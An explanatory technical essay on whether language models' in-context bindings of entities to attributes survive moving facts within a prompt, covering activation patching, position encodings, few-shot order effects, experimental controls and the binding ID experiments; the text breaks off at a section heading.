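# Position independence of in-context entity representations: does a model's binding of a fact survive moving the fact?

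## What it means for a stored fact not to depend on its place in the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text, called the prompt, continues. Prompts often contain facts that were absent from the model's training data, such as which of two people likes tea, followed by questions about those facts. To answer, the model needs both the facts and a record of which person each fact is about. Researchers call the link between a thing and the facts given about it in the prompt *binding*. Position independence is the hypothesis that this link does not depend on where the fact appears in the prompt. Moving the sentence about tea further down should not change which person the model links to tea.

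Whether a model's binding of a fact survives moving the fact depends on what we mean by position and what counts as the binding surviving. We need to define both, and explain some technical background, before any experiment makes sense.

### The binding task

In the prompt "Ann likes tea. Bob likes jam. What does Ann like?", Ann and Bob are the entities, tea and jam are the attributes, and the right answer is "tea". Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, describe the general form, in which a context pairs entities with an equal number of attributes and the model then answers a question about each entity. Their main version pairs names with countries ("Alice lives in the capital city of France") and asks for the city. They chose names and countries that are one token each, so that every entity and attribute has a definite place.

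A test of binding needs at least two people in the prompt, because with only Ann, a model could answer by repeating the one food mentioned. With Ann and Bob, a model that stored just a list of foods would be right about half the time. The model can't learn the pairing in training, because the next prompt may pair Ann with the jam. It has to represent the link in the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, whereas it can store a fact like the capital of France in its weights.

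### From tokens to an answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is called an activation. The model computes its prediction from the residual stream at the last token, after the final layer.

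Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies the activation x_m at token m by a matrix W_q to get a query, and multiplies the activation x_n at each candidate token n by a matrix W_k to get a key. The dot product of the query and key is the score of n for m. The layer turns these scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to average a third set of vectors (the values), and adds the result to the stream at m.

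In the models discussed here, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. So the activation at "tea" can contain information about Ann, but the activation at the first "Ann" in the prompt can't contain information about tea. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) summarise earlier work as finding that models gather information about a group of entities at the group's last entity token, which is the only one that can attend to all the others.

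### Replacing an activation to see what it does

Most of the evidence on binding comes from activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrite a chosen activation with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation helps determine which landmark the answer concerns. The comparison does not test for properties the two prompts share, such as being in English and being about a location.

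In the binding task, the original run uses the prompt about Ann, and its answer is "tea". The second run has the same two facts but ends "What does Bob like?", and its answer is "jam". Suppose we copy the activation at the final question mark, at some middle layer, from the second run into the original, and the model now answers "jam". The activation evidently affected the answer, but we can't tell what it held. It could have been the name Bob, a reference to the second fact, or already the word "jam", since each would lead to the same new answer.

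How much of that ambiguity remains depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a prompt in which "John and Mary" go to a store and John gives some milk to someone. The prompt ends just before the recipient's name, so the next word should be "Mary". If the second prompt keeps "John and Mary" but has Mary give the milk, the recipient changes from Mary, the second name, to John, the first. A patch will then pick up both the name and its position. If the second prompt begins "Mary and John" and has Mary give the milk, the recipient is John but is still the second name, so the patch picks up only the name.

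The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary. The two tests can disagree when two parts of a network can each do the same job, because breaking the part that normally does it may change nothing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that different choices of metric and method can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

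Later tokens attend to earlier ones, so changing the activation at "tea" would ordinarily also change what the model computes at "Bob" and "jam". Feng and Steinhardt prevent this by freezing the activations of the later fact at their original values. This lets them test what the model stores at a token without also testing how it came to store it.

### How position enters the computation

The attention score above depends on the content of two tokens, not their positions. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) expresses this as `Attn(PX) = P Attn(X)`, which means that shuffling the input tokens X with a permutation P shuffles the outputs in the same way and otherwise leaves them unchanged. The equation assumes that every token can attend to every other. Such a network would compute the same output for each word in "Ann likes tea" as in "tea likes Ann". Designers deal with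 this in several ways, three of which matter here.

The oldest of the three is the learned absolute position embedding. The model has a table with one vector for each position in the prompt, and adds the vector for position i to the embedding of the token at position i before the first layer. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use this method. The residual stream therefore contains position mixed with word identity from the first layer on, and the model has no vector for positions beyond its table.

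Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, adds nothing to the stream. Inside each attention layer it rotates the query by an angle proportional to the place m of its token, and the key by an angle proportional to n. With R_m for the rotation that belongs to place m, the score is

`(R_m W_q x_m)^T (R_n W_k x_n) = x_m^T W_q^T R_(n-m) W_k x_n`

The left side equals the right because transposing a rotation reverses it, and turning back by m and then forward by n is the same as turning by n − m. Each rotated vector still depends on its absolute position, but the score depends on position only through the difference n − m. If the question mark is token 12 and "tea" is token 2, the rotation between them is R_(-10), and it is still R_(-10) if they move to positions 17 and 7.

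RoPE splits the vectors into pairs of coordinates and turns each pair at its own speed. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, give the standard speeds as one radian per token for the fastest pair and about one ten-thousandth of a radian for the slowest. Five extra tokens between a fact and a question therefore turn the fastest pair by five radians, most of a full circle, and the slowest by 0.0005. They found that queries and keys in Gemma 7B have most of their length in the slow pairs, so many scores should change little when a fact moves by a few tokens. A few attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) instead use the fast pairs to pick out a token at an exact position, such as the preceding one. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, caution that the slow pairs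 also vary with distance, only more gradually.

RoPE does not necessarily make distant tokens count for less, although this is commonly believed and Su and colleagues listed such a decay among its properties. Barbero and colleagues show that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose attention weight peaks at exactly that distance.

RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, as *RoVE* (2026) notes in proposing to rotate values too. The information attention copies from one token to another is therefore unrotated, and RoPE never writes a token's position directly into the residual stream. This allowed Feng and Steinhardt to give a stored activation a new apparent position without changing the activation itself.

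NoPE, for "no position encoding", uses the plain dot product of query and key. Order still affects attention when tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, since the first token can attend to one token and the tenth to ten. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that the hidden layers of such models contain some information about absolute position, and conjectures that the models get it by counting the tokens available to attend to. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that one layer without position encoding can recover a token's absolute position, and that later layers can turn this into distances. A head might recover absolute position by spreading its weight evenly, which gives the first token a weight of one half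 at the second token, one third at the third, and so on. Barbero and colleagues doubt that the proof is very relevant to practice, because it relies on a theorem about what sufficiently large networks can approximate.

A RoPE model also has backward-looking attention, so it can do the same counting. The cancellation in the formula makes each attention score independent of absolute position, given the two activations, but the activations themselves can still come to contain absolute position.

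Most binding experiments use RoPE models. Llama 3 applies RoPE throughout, but *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) describes a trend towards hybrids. SmolLM3 and Command R7B, for instance, use RoPE in some layers and NoPE in others. According to Li, Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding in its attention layers and gets its sensitivity to order from a recurrent component. There is no public account of GPT-4's position encoding.

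### Three ways to say where a fact stands

In this section, each word and punctuation mark of the example counts as one token, and numbering starts at zero. "Ann" is token 0, "tea" is token 2 and the final question mark is token 12. Real tokenizers may split words differently, and prompts for chat models begin with extra tokens.

The *token index* of "tea" is the number of tokens before it, here 2. Its *token distance* is its distance from the question, which is 12 − 2 = 10 when measured to the question mark, where the model produces its answer. Its *order of mention* is 1, because it belongs to the first fact stated. Which of these numbers change depends on how the prompt is edited.

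| Prompt | Token index of "tea" | Token distance | Order of mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann likes tea. Bob likes jam. What does Ann like? | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Five filler tokens in front | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Five filler tokens after the first fact | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| The two facts swapped | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Four filler tokens in front | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| "Cal likes figs." in front | 6 | 10 | 2 |

Swapping the facts is the least informative edit, because it changes index, distance and order together. Index and distance always add up to the index of the question mark, so in a prompt of fixed length one cannot change without the other. Adding filler changes the length, so it can change one and leave the other fixed. The last two rows isolate order. Four tokens of filler and the four-token fact about Cal put "tea" at the same index and the same distance, but only Cal's fact makes it second. However, Cal's fact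 also adds a third person and a third possible answer, so if the model did worse there, that addition might be the reason.

In the row with filler after the first fact, the activations at "tea" are identical to those in the original prompt at every layer, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and neither the text before "tea" nor its index has changed. (This fails for some long-context variants of RoPE, which rescale the rotations with the length of the prompt.) If the answer changes, the cause must therefore lie in the computation at later tokens. When the filler comes before the original prompt, "tea" can attend to it, so its activations may change even though the distances between the original tokens stay the same.

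*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) formally defines order of mention. A context states facts f_1 to f_n, and a fact's order of mention is its subscript, regardless of the fact's length or whom it is about. In "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David.", swapping Bob and David changes the content of the facts but not their order, while swapping the two sentences changes only their order. Rewriting the first sentence as "Bob is loved by Alice" changes neither, although it adds tokens. The subscripts number the facts, not the names, so Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact.

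The literature uses "position" for different things. Feng and Steinhardt call a stored activation position independent if changing its apparent token position has little effect. The positional mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe is retrieval by the order of the clause containing the fact, such as first, second or fifth. A model could easily have both properties. For example, it could find Ann's food as "the food in the first fact" whether that fact began at token 0 or token 700.

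### What can stay the same after a move

If a researcher moves a fact within the prompt and reports that the binding held, this could mean that the model's answer, the stored vector, or the vector's effect stayed the same.

The weakest claim is that the model still answers "tea" after the fact is moved. This matters to anyone who uses the model, but it is weak evidence about how the model stores the fact, since the model may encode it quite differently in the new place or retrieve it in a different way.

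The claim about the vector is that the activation at "tea" after the move resembles the one before. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A high cosine doesn't show that the binding survived, because most of an activation may have nothing to do with binding. Suppose the activation is a component of length 10 for the word "tea" plus one of length 1, at right angles to it, that marks whose tea it is. Reversing the small component assigns the tea to Bob, yet the cosine between the original and changed vectors is 99/101, or about 0.98. Two vectors may also have a low cosine only because they differ in directions that later layers ignore.

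The claim about what the vector does is causal, so only an intervention such as patching can test it. We can replace the original fact's activation with the one from the moved fact and check whether the model still pairs Ann with the tea. One such causal claim is the hypothesis that models attach a binding ID, a label independent of the words, to an entity and its attribute.

Models with similar cosine scores can differ widely in how they respond to an intervention. Zhou measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second. In prompts with new names, this change had an average cosine with the mean change from other prompts of 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B. In a harder test, Zhou added mean changes of this kind to the activation in new lists of four facts. Qwen then answered with the intended fact in 84.1% of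 cases, but Llama did so in only 36.2%.

### Invariance and equivariance

"Does not depend on position" suggests that nothing changes when the fact moves, a property called *invariance*. If T is an edit to a prompt C, such as swapping the two facts, and g is whatever we measure, then g is invariant under T when g(T(C)) = g(C). For example, the right answer to "What does Ann like?" is invariant under swapping.

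A quantity is *equivariant* when it changes with the input and its new value can be worked out from the old value and the edit. Li's equation for attention without positions is an example, since shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way. Order of mention is another, since swapping the facts moves Ann's from first to second, and a correct record of order should change to match.

Zhou's hypothesis implies both invariance and equivariance. It assigns each place p in the order of mention a vector a_p, the same in all prompts, and says that a question about the p-th fact moves the model's state to a_p, plus a prompt-specific offset. If the names or foods change, a_p should stay the same, which is invariance. If the fact moves from place p to place π(p), the state for the same question should move to a_π(p), which is equivariance. With two facts, swapping their places should therefore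 reverse the sign of the change in state between asking about one person and asking about the other.

A model can therefore give invariant answers from an equivariant record. Suppose it marks each food with the order of its fact (an ordering ID). When the question names Ann, the model looks up the order of Ann's fact and fetches the food with the matching mark. The swap changes both the order of Ann's fact and the mark on "tea" from "first" to "second", so the model still answers "tea". We would expect this model to score perfectly on reordered prompts, even though everything it stores about Ann's tea depends on order.

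## Shifting a few-shot prompt: what the result can and cannot show

The simplest test of position independence is to edit the prompt so that a fact appears at a different position and see whether the answer changes. This requires no access to the model's activations. Researchers often run such tests on few-shot prompts, which give several solved examples (demonstrations) before the question, because demonstrations are easy to add, remove and reorder. But nearly every edit changes several things besides the fact's position, and one kind of shift can't change a RoPE model's answer at all.

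### One prompt and eight edits

In the prompt "tea -> foo. rain -> bar. jam -> foo. snow ->", the invented label "foo" goes with food and "bar" with weather, so the right answer is "bar". The fact to follow is the second demonstration, the only one that labels a weather word. If each word, arrow and full stop is one token and counting starts at 0, its label is token 6 and the final arrow, where the model produces its answer, is token 13.

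| Edit | Index of rain's "bar" | Distance to final arrow | Order of mention | Number of demonstrations | Earlier text it can attend to | Count of foo / bar | Last label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | tea | 2 / 1 | foo |
| "wind -> bar." added in front | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 | wind, tea | 2 / 2 | foo |
| Tea removed | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | none | 1 / 1 | foo |
| Jam removed | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | tea | 1 / 1 | bar |
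| Tea and rain swapped | 2 | 11 | 1 | 3 | none | 2 / 1 | foo |
| Rain and jam swapped | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | tea, jam | 2 / 1 | bar |
| Four filler tokens in front | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | filler, tea | 2 / 1 | foo |
| Four filler tokens before "snow" | 6 | 11 | 2 | 3 | tea | 2 / 1 | foo |
| Same text, every position number raised by 4 | 6 (numbered 10) | 7 | 2 | 3 | tea | 2 / 1 | foo |

Every edit that adds, removes or reorders demonstrations changes at least three columns. Some of the side effects are easy to miss. For example, removing the tea demonstration leaves each label appearing only once. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts of this kind in three models with three to four billion parameters. They found that the attention heads that fetch a label do so only if some label has already appeared twice. Otherwise these heads attend to the first token of the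 prompt and favour no label. If our short prompt works in the same way, removing the tea demonstration could make the model fail the question about snow, even though we haven't edited the fact about rain.

Adding the wind demonstration also gives the model a second example of labelled weather, so a correct answer no longer shows that the model can still use the first.

Swapping rain and jam makes "bar" the last label before the question. A model that tends to repeat the latest label will then answer "bar" without using the pairing. *Seeing the Unseen*, a 2026 paper on detecting illicit advertising, gives an example of this tendency, reporting that the rate of false alarms fluctuated significantly depending on whether the label nearest the question was "illicit" or "benign".

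### Why a constant shift is no test

The last row of the table leaves the text alone and adds a constant c to every position number. In a RoPE model, the attention score between tokens m and n contains position only through the rotation R_(n−m), and

`(n + c) − (m + c) = n − m`

So every attention score stays the same as long as the activations do, and the activations entering the first layer contain no position information. Each token can attend to the same earlier tokens as before, so equal scores give equal attention weights. The value vectors aren't rotated, so the first layer's output is also unchanged. The second layer therefore receives the same input, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. The answer can't change, except through rounding error.

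This argument holds for any weights, so a RoPE network with random weights passes the test as well as a trained one. A model that always answered with the label seven tokens back would also pass, because the shift doesn't change distances. Feng and Steinhardt's experiment avoids this problem by giving new positions to only some of the stored activations, which changes the differences n − m.

### Why real text in front is different

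Filler in front of the prompt also raises every original token's index by a constant, but the original tokens can attend to it. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) derives what this does to one attention head. Let z be the head's output at some token without the added text and z_ctx its output with it. Let λ be the share of attention that goes to the added tokens, r the average value the head collects from them, and z_X the average it now collects from the original tokens. Then

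`z_ctx − z = λ r − λ z + (1 − λ)(z_X − z)`

The first term is what the added text contributes to the head's output. The second is the attention it takes from everything else. If filler receives a fifth of the attention and contributes nothing, the head's output shrinks to 80% of what it was. The third term covers changes in the representations of the original tokens, which have also attended to the filler in earlier layers.

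Filler may also change the first token. Many heads put much of their attention on this token, called an attention sink, when they have little else to retrieve. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on which token it is. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that heads pass this information on to later tokens. Qwen-2.5-3B adds no start marker, so its first token is whatever the prompt begins with. In two of its heads, the identity of that token explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of the head's output. Llama and Mistral models put a fixed marker at the start, so ordinary filler leaves the first token unchanged but moves every original token further away from it.

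The backward-looking attention described earlier also reveals how far into the prompt a token stands. Suppose a head's scores depend only on distance, through some function f. The weight that token i gives to token j is then

`a_ij = exp(f(i − j)) / Z_i`, where `Z_i = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + ... + exp(f(i))`

The numerator depends only on distance, but the sum Z_i has more terms for later tokens. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much better they could predict attention scores when they used absolute position as well as distance. In Llama-3.2-3B, absolute position explained a further 30% of the variance when the attending token was among the first 5, 8% for tokens 6 to 12, 3% for tokens 13 to 25, and less than 2% after that.

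Our example is only 14 tokens long, so even a little filler moves it through the range where absolute position matters most. The same filler would matter less in a prompt that already began with a page of text. Ruscio and colleagues did not test whether the effect changes the models' answers, so it may be harmless in practice. Still, because of this effect, a small change in activations after a shift may have nothing to do with binding.

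### Absolute position tags in GPT-2

Even the constant shift can change the activations of a model with learned absolute embeddings. With e_i for the word's vector at position i and p_i for the position vector that GPT-2 adds to it, the first layer's score, leaving aside a normalisation step, is

`(e_m + p_m)^T W_q^T W_k (e_n + p_n)`

Multiplying this out gives four products, three of which contain a position vector. Raising every position number by four replaces p_m and p_n with other rows of the table. Nothing in the architecture makes these changes cancel, so a GPT-2 that passed the test would have had to learn to make them cancel.

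Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found that five heads in the second and third layers of GPT-2 small write absolute position into the residual stream a second time. For a given word, a linear function of the learned position vector explained 61% to 67% of the variation in each head's output. Distance to the attended token explained less. In one head that attends over a wide range of distances, distance explained 26% of the variation and the position vector 66%, and adding distance to the position vector explained nothing more.

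Three of these heads attend almost entirely to the first token, whose value vector is always the same. How much they attend to it varies smoothly with the position of the attending token, so their output indicates how far into the text that token is. The five heads write mostly in directions that the original position vectors hardly use, and later layers depend on this output. When Adler and colleagues removed these directions from the five heads' outputs, the model's average next-token loss rose by 0.0117 nats, ten times as much as when they removed random directions. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers, which suggests that the tags help the model continue sequences. They did not test binding. In Gemma-2-2B, which uses RoPE, they found no such group of heads.

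The vector at "bar" in GPT-2 therefore changes when the fact moves, whether or not the model's binding depends on position. We should expect a lower cosine between the old and new vectors in either case.

### When the answer changes

Reordering demonstrations changes a model's answers. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts the early findings. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2021 that order alone could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that performance ranged from close to guessing to close to the best published results, depending on the order.

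Newer models are less sensitive to the order of demonstrations, but it still affects them. Li and colleagues took ten sets of demonstrations for each task and tried each set in ten orders. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set, and 2.3 points across different sets in the same order. The order therefore mattered almost as much as the choice of examples, and slightly more in GPT-5 nano.

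Average accuracy can hide much larger changes in individual answers, because flips from wrong to right offset flips from right to wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, gave ten models 25 labelled film reviews and asked them to rate new ones. They counted an answer as flipped if any of several orders changed it. By this measure, reordering flipped 10% of answers in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 33% in Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest and highest rates among the ten models.

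Moving the whole block of demonstrations can have a larger effect. When the same researchers put some or all of the demonstrations after the review to be rated, up to 61.5% of answers flipped (in Claude Sonnet 4.5). *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) found that putting a block of five demonstrations after the question flipped over 30% of answers in question-answering tasks without making them more accurate. Larger models' answers generally flipped less often. However, these edits change more than position, because the question's tokens can't attend to demonstrations that come after them.

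*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that as the number of demonstrations grows, their order matters less in classification tasks but more when the demonstrations are worked solutions to reasoning problems.

These results don't show that models lose track of facts when the facts move. A model can rate a film review without any demonstrations, so a flipped rating doesn't mean that it has lost a pairing. Even when the answer does depend on a pairing in the prompt, the pairing may be intact and the error may come from a bias in the step that reads it.

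In the circuit Gao and Gao describe, the activation at each label token stores both the label's identity and the class of the example before it. Heads in later layers compare the question's class with the stored classes and copy the labels whose classes match. Gao and Gao measured how their edits changed the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, swapping the two labels throughout the prompt changed the margin by −7.18 nats. Patching only the values at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29, reproduced 86% of this change. Replacing one example with one of the other class changed the margin by −2.87 nats, and patching the keys at the label tokens in the same layers reproduced −2.35 nats of that. The label token therefore stores the link between class and label before the question appears.

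A separate group of about two dozen heads suppresses whichever label came last. When Gao and Gao disabled this group, the margin nearly tripled, but the model became biased towards the most recent label. So the circuit also has an order preference, separate from the stored pairs, that acts on the result of the lookup. If the suppression and the bias towards the most recent label don't cancel exactly on some prompt, reordering the examples can flip the answer even though every stored pair is intact.

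*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) similarly describes failures in which the model attends to the wrong demonstration and copies its output. It also reports that order matters more when the mapping is arbitrary, so that the model's prior knowledge can't help. This is true of the mapping in any binding task. But attending to the wrong demonstration could still result from a fault in storage, because where a head attends depends partly on keys computed from the stored activations. Only an intervention on those activations could show whether the fault is in storage or retrieval.

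In a more drastic test, Adler and colleagues also shuffled the tokens of few-shot prompts at random, which raised the loss on the answer by 5.9 nats in GPT-2 and 6.3 in Gemma-2-2B. Shuffling single tokens destroys the facts by breaking up the pairs, so this increase does not measure sensitivity to where the facts are.

### When the answer stays the same

A right answer after the prompt is reordered is no easier to interpret. As the example of Ann's tea showed, a model that stores only order of mention will also answer correctly, because it records the new order when it processes the new prompt. However many reorders it gets right, we can't tell it apart from a model that stores a direct link between weather and "bar".

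Copying by induction heads is another possibility. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If our prompt ended with "rain ->" instead of "snow ->", a model could find the earlier "rain ->" and repeat the next token. This works wherever the demonstration appears, and the model doesn't need to represent which label belongs to weather. A model could also answer the original "snow ->" prompt by elimination, since snow is not a food and only one other label is available.

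Demonstrations can teach a positional shortcut. Suppose each one states two facts and then asks about the person in the first, as in "Dan likes tea. Eve likes jam. Dan: tea." A model could learn to give the first food mentioned. This shortcut would produce the correct answer if the final question also concerned the first fact. If we then moved that fact to second place, the model would answer wrongly even if it had stored both facts correctly.

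### What thirty-two demonstrations do to a stored map

Answers alone can mislead in both directions, so we also need to examine the representation. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) kept a final problem fixed and put 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 solved problems before it. Each problem places fruits on the nodes of a hidden grid. The prompt lists the fruits passed on a random walk of 48 to 80 nodes and gives a few pairs of fruits that lie two steps apart in one direction. The model must then complete another pair. As with Ann's liking for tea, the model can learn a fruit's place on the grid only from the prompt. Each solved problem arranged the fruits differently, so the model could not reuse an earlier map.

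Accuracy rose with the number of solved problems in three Qwen3 models, on all five grid shapes, but the geometry of the map stayed much the same. The researchers tested this with probes, small models that predict a property from activations. The probes reduced each fruit's activation to two coordinates (four for one grid shape) and predicted that two fruits were neighbours if their coordinates were close. Probes trained and tested with the same number of solved problems worked about equally well with 0 problems and with 32. A second measure, which compares the distances between neighbours' activations with the distances between all pairs, also stayed nearly constant.

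The map's place in the activation space changed with the number of solved problems in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts with solved problems failed to read the map in prompts without any, and transfer got worse as the difference in the number of problems grew. The subspaces that the probes used also overlapped less, and the largest change was between prompts with no solved problems and prompts with some. Each further increase in the number of problems moved the subspace less.

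Matsutani and colleagues also found that the average activation moved in a direction nearly at right angles to the map's subspace. This is weak evidence on its own, because almost any direction would be nearly at right angles to it. In the 2,560 dimensions of the smallest model, a random vector typically lies about 88 degrees from a given plane. A uniform shift also could not have made the probes fail, because they use only the differences between fruits' activations, and adding the same vector to every fruit leaves those differences unchanged. The loss of transfer shows that the subspace itself rotated, and the researchers also base their interpretation on this.

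Qwen3 uses RoPE, so increasing all of the final problem's position numbers by the same amount would not have changed its activations. The change must have come from the presence of the earlier text. This does not show whether the solved problems mattered because the model learned from them or only because of their length. A comparison with unrelated text of equal length could settle that.

The answer also depended more on the map when the prompt included solved problems. Erasing the map from the activations, rather than a random part of the same size, hurt the prediction more in these prompts than in prompts without solved problems. The model could evidently represent the grid well without solved problems but make little use of it. A probe trained on one prompt and applied to another could therefore suggest that the map had vanished, while a retrained probe would show that it was intact.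 Neither would show whether later layers used it.

### Causal vectors that change with the format

Work on function vectors also shows that what affects the answer can differ from what stays constant. A function vector is the summed output of a few attention heads that activation patching has identified as driving a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding it to the activations in another prompt can make the model perform that task. Because this works across contexts, researchers have often taken such vectors to represent the task itself, regardless of how the prompt presents it.

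*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compares function vectors for seven tasks, each in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a type of format, but were nearly orthogonal between open questions and multiple choice. The paper also identifies attention heads whose outputs are similar for the same task regardless of format, and calls the sum of their outputs a concept vector. The top five concept-vector heads and the top five function-vector heads did not overlap in any of the four models.

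They compared function vectors with concept vectors in prompts that mixed antonyms with translation into French. For the word "salty", a function vector taken from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A function vector taken from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from the same two sources raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 and 35 points, respectively. In general, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Patching from one format into another still identified the function-vector heads as the causal ones.

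Opiełka and colleagues studied changes in prompt format rather than position, and function vectors, which represent a task rather than a fact such as who likes tea. Their results therefore don't tell us how binding behaves. The results do show that an activation can control the answer and still change greatly with the prompt, and that the most stable activations need not be the ones that affect the answer most. A shift experiment has to measure both how stable an activation is and how much it affects the answer.

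### Controls for a shift experiment

A sound experiment starts with prompts that match token for token except in one place. Gao and Gao built such pairs and, as a control, replaced an example with another of the same class and length. This moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, compared with −2.87 when the class changed, so the larger effect did not come from the change of wording. To apply similar controls to a moved fact, an experimenter can swap it with a demonstration of the same length, and compare adding a demonstration with adding the same number of filler tokens. The ordering ID experiments apply the filler idea to whole datasets.

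The mix of labels and the last label should stay the same across all versions of the prompt. If the last label must change, the experimenter can ask about both classes. A bias towards the latest label then helps with the question about snow and hurts with one about milk, so it shows up as a difference between the two results. All versions should begin with the same neutral text, longer than about 25 tokens, so that the first token stays fixed and the shift happens where absolute position has little influence.

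To rule out copying, the final question needs names and answers that don't appear in the demonstrations, and the demonstrations should not always ask about the fact in the same position. Matsutani and colleagues similarly excluded questions whose answer stood exactly two places from the given fruit in the random walk, but still list elimination of candidates as one possible source of the improvement.

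The experimenter should measure average accuracy but also count how many individual answers flip, and compare that count with the number that flip between two runs of the same prompt. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for another edit, reversing the numbering of the labels, with some randomness in how the models chose their answers. In four of the ten models, the edit did not flip significantly more answers than running the same prompt again.

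To support a claim about the stored binding, the experiment must also patch activations from the moved fact into the original prompt and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. It also needs a control prompt with a different binding, such as one with the labels exchanged. If patching from the control prompt does not change the answer either, the patch has missed the binding, and the unchanged answer after a move is not evidence that the binding survived.

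## Moving stored activations to new positions: the binding ID experiment

The term "position independence", as applied to bindings, comes from Feng and Steinhardt (October 2023; ICLR 2024). They had the model process the facts once, saved the activations, and then changed only the positions these activations seemed to occupy when the model read the question. Unlike most of the prompt edits described above, this kept the words, the number of facts and the text each fact could attend to the same.

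### Binding IDs and two predictions

Their hypothesis is that the model gives each pair of entity and attribute a binding ID and stores it with both. The ID doesn't depend on the words. For the k-th pair, counting from zero, it is simply k. They write the activation of entity e in pair k as Γ_E(e, k) and the activation of attribute a as Γ_A(a, k), where the binding functions Γ_E and Γ_A combine a word with an ID. After "Ann likes tea. Bob likes jam.", the model would hold

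`Γ_E(Ann, 0), Γ_A(tea, 0), Γ_E(Bob, 1), Γ_A(jam, 1)`

Under the hypothesis, the model answers a question about Bob by finding Bob's ID, which is 1, and returning the attribute with the same ID. Nothing else in these activations should affect the answer.

This leads to two predictions. The first is *factorizability*. Suppose another prompt begins "Cal likes figs. Dee likes rice.", so that the activation at "figs" is Γ_A(figs, 0). If we copy that activation over the one at "tea" in the original prompt, the model should answer that Ann likes figs, because its ID still matches Ann's.

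The second prediction is *position independence*. If the activations of "tea" and "jam" trade positions, the model should still link Ann to tea, because it searches by ID, not position.

### Replacing one half of a pair

Feng and Steinhardt tested both predictions in LLaMA-30b, a 2023 language model from Meta. They used the capitals task described earlier, with 100 contexts of two pairs each. A context might read "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." The model must then complete a sentence such as "Bob lives in the city of". For each entity, they replaced the activations at the name and the token after it, because they had found that both carry the entity's binding information.

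The results matched the first prediction. When they replaced the first country's activation with one from another context, the new country's capital became the likely answer for the first person, and the answer for the second person stayed the same. When they replaced both the first name and the first country, the model answered a question about the new name with the new country's capital. Asked about the old name, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates. So the tokens they left alone, such as the full stop after "France", held no usable copy of the original pair. This matters for the position test, which also leaves those tokens alone.

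Factorizability rules out the simple possibility that the model stores a binding by putting the person's name in the activation at the food. If the activation at "figs" contained Cal's name, the model would not use it to answer a question about Ann.

The activation at "figs" got its ID in a prompt about Cal and Dee, and that ID matched Ann's in a different prompt. If the model assigned IDs independently in each prompt, they would match only by chance, so the ID must come from something that the first pairs of the two prompts share. All the contexts followed one template with one-token names and countries, so the first pairs shared both their order of mention and their token indices. The IDs therefore probably depend on where each fact appeared in its original prompt, even though the model can later use them regardless of position.

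### How to move an activation without changing it

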